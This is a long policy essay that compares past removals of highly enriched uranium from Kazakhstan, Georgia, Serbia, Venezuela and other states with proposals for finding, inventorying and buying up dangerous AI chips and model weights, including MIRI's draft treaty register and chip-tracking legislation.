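Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat*, a 1995 account by the scholar William Potter, mentions the removal of "more than the declared inventory" of HEU. The published figures don't settle whether this is right. Harahan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative put the HEU removed at 581 kilograms, less than the 600 kilograms in Mette's note. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) gives 558 kilograms of U-235 alone, which implies about 620 kilograms of HEU at the measured enrichment. The after-action reviewers wrote of roughly 600 kilograms of U-235, which would mean about 670 kilograms of HEU. Some of these writers have probably confused the weight of the uranium with the weight of the U-235 in it.

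The plant plausibly held more uranium than its own books showed, since the staff kept them by hand and some of the uranium was in residues and graphite. The gap is much clearer in Russia's figures. Russia's atomic energy ministry said that Ulba should have had only about 194 kilograms of uranium-beryllium alloy and uranium oxide, a third of what the Americans took away. The ministry may have been trying to save face, as Laumulin suspects, but it may also have lost track of the material and given a figure it believed.

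### What Kazakhstan received

In March 1994 the United States offered $16,000 per kilogram, or about $10 million in total. Harahan's figure for what Kazakhstan eventually received is $15 million to $20 million in cash and goods, and his is the best available account because it is an official history and itemises the package:

- $7.7 million of medical equipment for five institutions in the Semipalatinsk region, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons
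- $2.2 million of medical equipment for the Ulba plant
- about $2 million of equipment for a national export control system
- $500,000 to prepare for and host IAEA inspections
- $7.8 million for seven research projects that employed scientists from the test site
- vehicles, cameras, computers and office machines for the National Nuclear Center.

The priced items total $20.2 million, which is above the top of Harahan's range even before any cash, cars or computers. The difference may come from how much of the package one counts as payment for the uranium, since Holgate recalled that Washington had "essentially beefed up" several programmes already under way in Kazakhstan.

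Other estimates vary more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives $10 million to $20 million, and Laumulin gives $15 million to $30 million. The Manassas Journal Messenger describes a $20 million aid package on top of the uranium's market value, which stayed secret at Kazakhstan's request. Shortly after the operation, Time cited a Pentagon source for a figure of about $100 million, but nothing in the itemised accounts supports a sum that large. Time put the cost of the transfer itself at $7 million.

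Starr said that serious talks on the aid package for Kazakhstan began only after the planes carrying the uranium had landed in the United States, and he took this as a sign of trust. Kazakhstan wanted more than the market price, which one official described to him as "giving me what I already have."

### Georgia, Serbia and Aktau

After Sapphire, Defense Secretary William Perry said that its conditions might have been unique and that no more such transfers were planned. But in April 1998 the United States helped carry out another, in which an American aircraft took about 5 kilograms of HEU, some of it in used fuel, from a closed research reactor near Tbilisi, Georgia. Georgia was willing to part with the uranium, but other countries were slow to accept it. Russia, which had inherited the Soviet role of supplier, discussed taking the material back but did not. American officials were wary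 of another environmental review, and France declined. Britain finally agreed, and the uranium went to the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland.

Placing 600 kilograms was easier than placing 5 because Oak Ridge already stored a great deal of HEU and had just passed an IAEA review, and the White House was pushing hard. Foreign governments had little reason to face complaints at home over a small amount of uranium from a small reactor.

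Serbia's Vinča institute, near Belgrade, had 48 kilograms of unused fuel enriched to 80%, enough for nearly two crude bombs. It also had a decaying store of used fuel, which was a worse problem for people living nearby. Serbian officials wanted help with both, but funding was an obstacle. US non-proliferation programmes could pay to move the unused fuel but had no legal authority to pay for cleaning up the used fuel.

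The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner had founded the year before, promised $5 million for the clean-up. In August 2002 the fresh fuel was flown to Russia under heavy guard, and the used fuel followed in 2010. The clean-up itself did little to prevent a bomb, but without the private money for it, the institute might have kept the material that could make one. *Global Cleanout* (Bleek, 2004) described such removals as an emerging approach to the threat from civil nuclear material.

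The uranium at Aktau, on Kazakhstan's Caspian coast, stayed in the country. A reactor there had 2,900 kilograms of unused fuel enriched to 26%. In a project that began in 2001, workers sent the fuel by train to Ulba, where engineers had improved security and built a line for down-blending. The IAEA monitored the transport and the blending. The work cost about $2 million, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Kazakhstan's state nuclear company, Kazatomprom, split equally.

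If the 2,900 kilograms refers to the uranium alone, it contained about 750 kilograms of U-235, more than the Sapphire material did. It was less dangerous per kilogram, because a bomb-maker would have wanted to enrich it further. Still, $2 million is a low price, and the seller kept a product it could use. Converting the fuel at home also meant that no foreign state had to accept it. The method required a plant that could do the work and that people trusted, but seven years earlier Starr's team had refused to leave uranium at Ulba under better locks.

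Kazakhstan kept Aktau's used fuel as well. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia security experts help Kazakhstan safely transport, store Soviet-era bomb materials* describes how workers put it into 60 casks weighing 100 tons each and sent them on a four-day train journey to long-term storage near the old nuclear test site. Ulba's reputation has recovered enough that the IAEA opened an LEU reserve there in 2017, and in 2026 Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's uranium at the plant.

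### Venezuela in 2026

Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor, south of Caracas, stopped operating in 1991, but its uranium stayed there for the next 35 years. In early January 2026, a US military operation captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife (Fox News, *US removes all enriched uranium from Venezuela reactor*, 2026). The removal was planned as relations gradually normalised afterwards, according to The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela* (2026). The two countries first discussed it in February, when the US energy secretary visited, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026).

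The removal was fast. Staff from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, and Venezuelan technicians took the fuel out of the reactor less than six weeks after the first site visit (NNSA, 2026). A night convoy guarded by the Venezuelan military drove it 100 miles to a port, according to the Washington Examiner's *US removes highly enriched uranium from Venezuelan research reactor*. A British ship then carried it to the United States. It reached the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, in early May (DOE Office of Environmental Management, *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission*, 2026). Technicians will turn the uranium into reactor fuel enriched to less than 20%.

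The NNSA's administrator credited the speed to President Trump's leadership and said the work would normally take years. But the agency also had three decades of practice and only one small site to clear. The cargo was 13.5 kilograms of uranium in used fuel, enriched to just above 20%. It contained less than 3 kilograms of U-235, compared with more than 500 in Project Sapphire. Nobody could have made a bomb from it without enriching it much further.

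Hostility between the two governments also only partly explains the 35-year delay. The long quarrel with Washington began under Hugo Chávez, who took office in 1999, and relations had been reasonably friendly for the first eight years the fuel sat there. Removing a small stock of barely weapons-usable uranium was probably not a priority for anyone until the United States had broader reasons to show results in Venezuela.

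### The totals and the shared procedure

Since 1996 the NNSA and its predecessors have removed more than 7,350 kilograms of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries, or confirmed its disposition. This total may include material that its owners converted without sending it abroad. It excludes Project Sapphire, which took place in 1994, and the much larger American purchase of uranium from Russian warheads. The total equals only about 0.4% of the HEU and separated plutonium that the world still holds, most of which belongs to states with nuclear weapons.

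| Removal | Material | Destination | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulba, Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg at 90% | United States | US law, funding and secrecy |
| Georgia, 1998 | About 5 kg of HEU | Britain | Finding a country to take it |
| Vinča, Serbia, 2002 | 48 kg at 80% | Russia | Clean-up that US programmes could not fund |
| Aktau, Kazakhstan, from 2001 | 2,900 kg at 26% | Ulba plant | Building a secure place to convert it |
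| Venezuela, 2026 | 13.5 kg at just above 20% | United States | Political relations and low priority |

The order varied, and some steps overlapped, but the work followed much the same course each time:

1. The holder reveals the material, or the buyer already knows about it, and somebody with authority over the site agrees to discuss it.
2. Experts visit, take samples or inspect the fuel, and look at the security.
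3. The governments choose a destination and deal with anyone else who might claim the material or block its route.
4. Lawyers find an authority to pay. If there is none, a private donor may be able to fill the gap.
5. The two sides agree on compensation, at least in outline.
6. Technicians count the material again as they pack it, because the first figure may be wrong.
7. Guards move it quickly and secretly, and the public hears about it after it has arrived.
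8. The recipient stores it or converts it into something that nobody can use in a bomb.

Packing and transport took weeks in the cases with reliable dates. The third and fourth steps caused most of the trouble in Kazakhstan, Georgia and Serbia, and a government could do much of that work before it has identified a particular holder. By 2026 the NNSA had standing staff, a known destination and partners with a suitable ship, whereas Starr's team had to arrange almost everything from scratch.

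### When it worked

None of these owners was still using the material. The submarine project had ended, the reactors in Georgia, Serbia and Venezuela had shut down, and the Aktau fuel had never gone into its reactor. The owners gave up a possible sale, but not a weapon or a business they depended on. A bankrupt AI start-up would be in a similar position, but a company that relies on a model for its income would lose that income.

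Kazakhstan also had its own reasons to want the uranium gone. Decades of Soviet nuclear tests had damaged people's health, and more than a million Kazakhstanis had signed petitions for a ban on testing, according to The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire*. Russia's indifference helped too, because the planes had to cross Russian airspace.

Kassenova considers trust between the two governments the most important condition. Kazakhstan's willingness to hand over the uranium before agreeing on the aid supports her view of Sapphire. But a removal can also work without a long history of trust, as it did in Venezuela only months after American forces had seized the country's president. In both cases, the government that controlled the site wanted the material out, or at least saw more to gain from letting it go.

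The record behind these conditions over-represents successes, because officials publicise them. Three cabinet secretaries announced Project Sapphire at a press conference two days after the last plane left Kazakhstan, and the NNSA publicised the Venezuelan shipment within days of its arrival. Officials had much less to announce when holders such as Belarus and Iran stalled or refused, and negotiators who hope to try again have a reason to keep quiet. There is therefore no figure for material that the United States asked for and did not get, so nobody can work out a success rate from the 7,350 kilograms. Even Sapphire looked smoother at the time than it had been, because the review that described the fire, the careless phone calls and the missing planes was secret. The journalist David Hoffman later obtained it through a freedom of information request, and the National Security Archive posted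 it for the operation's twentieth anniversary.

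## Finding the weights, the chips and their holders

In Kazakhstan, the holder of the uranium approached the buyer. Bankrupt AI firms may make similar offers, but other holders will keep quiet, and some will not realise that what they have is dangerous. A government would therefore need an inventory of the weights and chips that exist, where they are and who controls them. It could probably compile a good inventory of large chip clusters. It could also list many copies of weights, but it could never show that the list was complete.

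### Starting with the invoices

Few companies make AI chips, and many chips pass through a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro on their way to a data centre. These companies' sales records are the best place to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through this supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They argue that a covert site may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training will let many sites work as one.

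An auditor can then compare what a company bought with what is on its racks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

Mismatched trade statistics can also suggest which border to watch, though they do not identify a warehouse or an owner. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

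Records are less useful when the seller's own staff are involved. US prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that allegedly sent them to China. A government can also require owners by law to declare their chips. Honest owners will mostly comply, and investigators can check the declarations against the invoices to find some of those who don't.

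### What size of cluster each method finds

An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws 70 megawatts before cooling and needs transmission lines that satellites can see. A cluster of 10,000 draws 7 megawatts and still gives off a lot of heat. A cluster of 1,000 draws 0.7 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary factories use.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough electricity to mask a large data centre's consumption. The table gives their ratings for a government searching its own territory, with cluster sizes in H100-equivalents.

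| Method | Very useful for | Some help for |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 and up | |
| Sales records | 1,000 and up | 16 to 100 |
| Inspections | 100 and up | 16 |
| Interviews with staff and suppliers | 100 and up | 16 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and up | 1,000 |
| Power use | | 10,000 and up |
| Location tracking through firmware | | 16 to 100 |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 1,000 |
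| Undercover deals | 16 to 100 | |
| Paying owners to come forward | 16 to 100 | 1,000 |
| Whistleblowers | | 16 and up |

These ratings are the judgement of four researchers, and some look generous. Mandatory reporting, for example, will find a 16-chip cluster only if the owner complies or someone else reveals it. But it is believable that remote methods generally find the big sites, while finding small ones depends on people such as a supplier, an electrician, a dealer or the owner.

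Someone who stole a trillion-weight model could run it on 16 H100s. The smallest cluster that satellites can detect with any reliability is about 600 times larger. A satellite search could therefore find most of the places where someone might train a dangerous model but miss nearly all of the places where someone might run one.

Even a visit may not establish where chips will end up. Epoch AI cites a broker calling himself William, who arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless lists these chips among those that smugglers allegedly diverted and resold.

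### Location checks on the chips themselves

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. This works with today's equipment, but the owner has to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, each chip could report its own location.

Scher and Thiergart describe how servers in known places could check a chip's location. The servers send the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and the servers time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

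The method's weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have another device near the server answer while the real chip is on a different continent. The method also gives only a rough location, which may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but a buyer looking for a failing company's cluster needs to know which building it is in.

Today's chips lack the built-in software (firmware) needed to track them. Manufacturers could include it in security updates that owners want anyway, but owners can refuse to update, as Scher and colleagues point out. They expect hardware that could resist a competent state to take another two to five years to develop. Inspection is therefore more dependable for chips already in use.

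### The world's stock and the missing chips

Companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis based largely on Epoch AI's data. With new capacity growing 2.5 times a year, the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026, without subtracting retired chips. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google-designed AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026.

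Nobody knows the exact total. Epoch AI's *Changelog* notes that in April 2026 its researchers found they had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the estimated total, which is more than Epoch's central estimate for all the chips ever smuggled into China.

That estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It would amount to about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000, about nine tenths of it from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The rest of the estimate depends on what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's middle assumption is a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. For the same known cases,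 a 10% share implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% share.

Epoch AI checked this against the market where the chips end up, using a search by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) that found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied around 100,000 H100s for sale in December 2024, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

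Epoch AI's estimate from the resale side, about 700,000, is close to its estimate of 530,000 from the export side. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's figure and Epoch AI's resale figure both build on work by CNAS. But there is little doubt that smuggling is happening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

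### Chip-tracking law in the United States

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the commerce secretary would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that this could be a signal that reveals a chip's location, an inspection or a statement by the company. The law's strength would depend heavily on which of these the secretary chose, because a company that smuggles chips would also sign a false statement.

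The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's engineers can judge feasibility better than its trade association can, so if Foster's account is accurate, cost and sales are probably bigger obstacles than technology.

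Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the bill's "periodic" inspections because an owner who knows the date can move the chips beforehand. She wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but her objection is a practical one.

The bill is not yet law. In November it was one of three chip bills the Senate was considering adding to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval that three export-control bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably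 one of them.

Even if the bill passes, it will not give the United States a full inventory. It covers only chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover a cluster in Texas or, it seems, one already running abroad until that cluster changed hands. The bill is meant to catch diversion to countries such as China, not to find chips whose owner has gone bankrupt or cannot keep thieves out.

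### MIRI's draft register

The fullest proposal for a worldwide inventory is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. It would require every cluster with more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

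The drafters chose 16 partly because individuals rarely own that many. The number also fits the treaty's limits on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 arithmetic operations, above which a training run would need approval, and about two years to reach 10^24, above which the treaty would ban it.

States would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find these clusters, gather them at declared sites and submit a register. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

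The 120-day deadline conflicts with the drafters' own timetable. They expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A state that kept to this timetable would therefore be in breach of the treaty for about 20 months.

Payment is meant to help with those small clusters. Under the storage and compensation programmes, a government could buy working chips and install them in a monitored facility, or owners could keep their chips but house them there, perhaps in return for subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. A broken chip would count as a working one until its destruction was certified. The drafters think these programmes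 could account for a large part of the domestic effort, which is plausible because an owner who comes forward saves the authorities a search that might fail.

Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their plan wastes effort tracking down old chips when new ones will soon outnumber them. They reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is convincing, since an old H100 can run a stolen model just as well after the world has made 50 million more chips.

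They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough, because some owners will refuse and China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding something. They concede that central monitoring could help an authoritarian government but consider the present race more dangerous, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A government that merely wants to buy out careless owners would need less surveillance and would find it harder to justify.

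Others might find the plan too mild, because while the chips exist, a state could seize its own data centres and quickly start a forbidden project. Destroying the chips and the factories could set it back a decade or more. The drafters chose monitoring as a compromise that lets people keep using existing AI. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

The most serious difficulty is that the 16-chip threshold would soon have to fall. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to drop to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three. If the fall were tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would be below two chips after one year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict AI research as well,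 which is a much bigger demand than a register. Without such restrictions, a buyer should treat any inventory of small clusters as useful for a year or two at most.

### What an inventory of weights can list

A cooperative developer could give auditors a list of the storage systems that hold the finished model, its checkpoints and its test versions, along with backups (including offline disks) and copies on rented cloud servers. A company that runs a trillion-weight model on 10,000 H100s, in groups of 16, has 625 copies loaded at once. The list would also have to name every partner that has received the file, such as an outside tester or a customer with its own machines, and every employee or contractor who has had permission to download it.

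Auditors can search other systems for copies of a weights file by its digital fingerprint, a short code that is the same for identical files. But any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so the search would miss a copy that somebody had encrypted, compressed or altered by even one weight. Access logs show who opened the file, if the system kept them and nobody tampered with them. Network records may reveal a transfer as large as a terabyte, but not a drive that someone carried out of the building.

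Accounting can reveal missing uranium more easily than stolen model weights. If a plant received 600 kilograms of uranium and can show only 550, something is wrong, although the records can be poor, as they were at Ulba. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so even a perfect audit of the developer's machines would look the same whether or not someone had stolen a copy.

Auditors could estimate the number of forgotten copies with a method ecologists use to count animals, which is to catch a sample twice and see how many animals turn up both times. Suppose one team finds 20 copies of a model and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the first list. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. The teams have found 23 different copies between them, so about two are probably still missing. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every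 copy is equally easy to find. Deliberately hidden copies, which matter most, break the second assumption.

For governments that want to monitor every running copy of a model, Scher and Thiergart favour keeping the weights inside one data centre and watching it closely. This has to begin before the first copy leaves. A government that starts later can still use an incomplete list of who holds copies to decide whether a purchase is worthwhile. If the list already includes a dozen partners with poor security, buying out the developer alone will achieve little.

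### Amnesties and undercover purchases

A government can try to find holdings missing from the list by inviting holders to come forward or by tricking them into revealing themselves. In an amnesty, the government promises not to punish people who declare illegal or unregistered holdings by a certain date, and it may also pay them. In an undercover purchase, an agent poses as a customer or dealer and waits for someone to make a deal.

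An amnesty for chips works better if owners think they might be caught. Suppose an owner has smuggled chips worth *V* and believes there is a chance *q* that the authorities will find them, confiscate them and impose a fine equal to their value. Keeping the chips is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qV*, or (1 − 2*q*)*V*. At a 10% chance of discovery, the government would have to offer at least 80% of the chips' value. At 25%, Epoch AI's middle assumption for smuggling, it would have to offer half, and at 50% the owner would gain nothing by keeping them. Good sales records make an amnesty cheaper because they lead owners to expect a higher chance of discovery, even if the authorities never trace most of the chips.

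Undercover purchases reach a different group, the dealers. Dealers have to advertise, which is how journalists and CNAS found them, and an agent who buys their stock takes it off the market. An owner who quietly uses a cluster has no reason to meet such an agent. The method is also harder to use abroad. Scher and colleagues warn that foreign stings would raise problems of sovereignty, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Undercover purchases can also encourage smuggling.

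For chips, it makes sense to offer the amnesty first and begin undercover purchases after the deadline. If both run at once, an owner who wants to surrender a cluster cannot tell whether the person offering to buy it will pay or arrest them. The amnesty should be short, because dishonest owners can use the time to move their chips.

Amnesties and undercover purchases work less well for weights than for nuclear material. Holders of weights are unlikely to be discovered, so the threat of punishment gives them little reason to accept an amnesty, and they can keep a copy of whatever they hand in. An undercover purchase of a stolen model can give the police grounds to arrest the seller and search the premises, but the purchase alone doesn't remove the seller's copies. An amnesty is more promising for employees and partners who have an old copy they should have deleted, since they gain nothing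 by keeping it and may only be afraid to admit they have it.

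## Why holders sell, stall or refuse

Once a government has found a dangerous model or cluster, it needs the holder's consent unless it is prepared to use force. Kazakhstan and Venezuela agreed to give up their uranium. Other holders have delayed, pulled out of agreements or refused, sometimes over material they hardly used.

### Ukraine gives up its uranium

After the Soviet collapse, Ukraine had HEU at research sites in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Sevastopol. Scientists at the Kharkiv institute resisted giving it up for years because they wanted it for research. In April 2010, at a nuclear security summit in Washington, President Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove all of the country's HEU within two years. The last shipment left for Russia in March 2012, bringing the total removed to about 234 kilograms. In return, the United States helped build a research facility in Kharkiv, costing roughly $73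 million, that produces neutrons using LEU, so the scientists could continue doing physics without HEU.

Two years later Russia seized Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. People often cite Ukraine as a warning against disarming, though this fits the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads it sent to Russia in the 1990s better than it fits the HEU. In return for the warheads, Ukraine received written assurances in 1994 that Russia, the United States and Britain would respect its borders. The HEU had never deterred anyone, since Ukraine had no programme to turn it into bombs. Removing it probably made the war less dangerous, because Sevastopol came under Russian control and shells later hit the Kharkiv institute. But a government deciding whether to trust a buyer may not distinguish between the warheads and the HEU.

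### Libya holds back the last casks

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003, and the United States soon removed most of his equipment. By November 2009, only 5.2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained, all of it in used reactor fuel. Technicians had packed the fuel into seven casks near Tripoli, and a Russian plane came to collect them, but Libya withheld permission and the plane left empty.

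According to leaked American cables, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the US ambassador that Libya was "fed up" with how slowly relations were improving. Libya's demands included military equipment and compensation for the centrifuges it had given up. The embassy warned that the site was poorly guarded and that heat from the fuel could crack the casks within about three months. The Americans assured Libya that they still wanted better relations, and the casks were flown out in December.

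Five kilograms is much too little for a crude bomb, so Libya's leverage came from the risk of a leak and the embarrassment of a failed operation. The material was also the last thing Libya could withhold. A buyer who still owes a seller something when the final shipment is due should expect the seller to use that shipment as leverage.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. North Korea's government said that year that the West had tricked Libya into disarming before attacking it, so Washington's treatment of Libya had become an argument for North Korea to refuse a similar deal.

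### Belarus and South Africa keep theirs

President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus complained in April 2010 that foreigners were telling him to hand over his country's HEU. He had not been invited to the Washington summit. In December his foreign minister agreed with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton that Belarus would give up the material by 2012, with American technical and financial help, and would be invited to the next summit. Less than three weeks later, the police beat and arrested protesters after a presidential election. The United States imposed sanctions and added more in August 2011. Belarus suspended the agreement within days. Estimates of the HEU still at the Sosny institute, near Minsk, range from about 80 to 280 kilograms.

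Belarus probably feared losing a bargaining chip more than losing the uranium itself. The sanctions were a response to the crackdown, not to anything involving the uranium, but the government imposing them was also asking Belarus to give the uranium up. A buyer that has other disputes with a holder may need to decide whether those disputes or the material should come first, or at least remove the material before the next dispute starts.

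South Africa's refusal is harder to explain, because the country was on good terms with Washington. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, leaving roughly 220 kilograms of HEU at the Pelindaba research centre. In November 2007 armed intruders broke into the site, reached an emergency control room and shot a member of staff. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2015 that President Barack Obama had written to President Jacob Zuma asking him to give up the material and had offered LEU worth about $5 million in exchange, but Zuma declined.

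South Africa said it could use the HEU to make medical isotopes, but it was already switching that work to LEU. Its diplomats also argued that the law allows any country to hold uranium for peaceful purposes at any enrichment, and that countries with thousands of warheads were in no position to object. This second argument was probably the important one, and neither five million dollars nor a better fence would resolve a complaint about unequal treatment.

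### The plutonium agreement with Russia

Two powerful holders can also agree to dispose of material together. In 2000 the United States and Russia each committed to disposing of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and the United States later promised up to $400 million towards Russia's costs. Both countries were to use the plutonium in reactor fuel, which would change its mix of isotopes and make it less suitable for weapons.

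The American fuel plant ran billions of dollars over budget, so the United States proposed to dilute its plutonium with other material and bury it. Russia objected that someone could dig the plutonium up and separate it again. The objection was technically fair, and the agreement required both sides to approve a change of method. President Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement in October 2016, but his conditions for resuming it went far beyond plutonium and included that the United States cut its forces in the newer NATO countries, lift its sanctions and compensate Russia for them. The dispute over Ukraine was evidently the main cause of the suspension, and the change of method gave him a defensible reason to cite.

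The agreement formally ended for Russia in October 2025, when parliament voted to withdraw and Putin signed the law. Neither country had disposed of its 34 tonnes.

### Iran's 440.9 kilograms

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). An enrichment plant has to remove about 988 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to reach 60%, and only four more to reach 90%. Enriched to 90%, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual measure. Inspectors do not know how much survived the bombing or where it is.

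Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium and sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. In 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%.

Negotiations then twice ended in bombing. The strikes of June 2025 began two days before a planned round of talks. In early 2026 Iran was offering to dilute its 60% uranium and was reportedly willing to enrich only to 3.67% or pause enrichment for several years, according to *Vance Suggests US Would Accept Iran Reducing Uranium Enrichment* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on an anti-war news site. The United States wanted enrichment to end permanently. The two sides were still talking on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's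 supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

A ceasefire followed in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum on June 18, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces the text, which an American official had read to reporters the day before the signing. Under the memorandum, the two sides would agree on how to deal with the enriched uranium, and the minimum would be down-blending it in Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States and its regional partners would draw up a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction and development. The United States would also free Iran's frozen funds and, in a final deal, end its sanctions on an agreed schedule.

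For 440.9 kilograms of uranium, $300 billion works out to $680 million per kilogram, compared with the $16,000 per kilogram that the United States offered Kazakhstan in 1994. But the money was clearly meant to end a war, and the uranium was one part of the deal. There was also only a proposal to draw up a funding plan, with no named donors.

Down-blending Iran's whole stock to 3.67% would have taken about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium and produced about 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed Iran to keep. A country with working centrifuges could enrich it again, which helps explain why Washington also wanted the material removed from Iran and enrichment ended.

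The governments disagreed about who had to act first. Under the memorandum, nuclear talks would start only after the United States had begun to lift its naval blockade, permit oil exports and release the funds. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran says deal with US closer than ever as Trump lashes out* reported that, six days before the signing, a senior White House official told AFP that Iran would receive none of its money until it had dismantled its nuclear programme and destroyed the stockpile. The 60 days allowed for a final deal ran out on August 17. Analysts blamed conflicting readings of the clauses, according to an Al Jazeera article in Dominican Republic Post's *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026).

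American leaders did not appear to need a deal badly. Iran Herald's *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial as "Persian tactic"* reports that in July Vice President JD Vance said "America wins either way" because the bombing had already destroyed Iran's ability to enrich. He may have meant to strengthen his negotiating position, but Iran had little reason to expect a generous price for its uranium from a buyer who said he did not need it.

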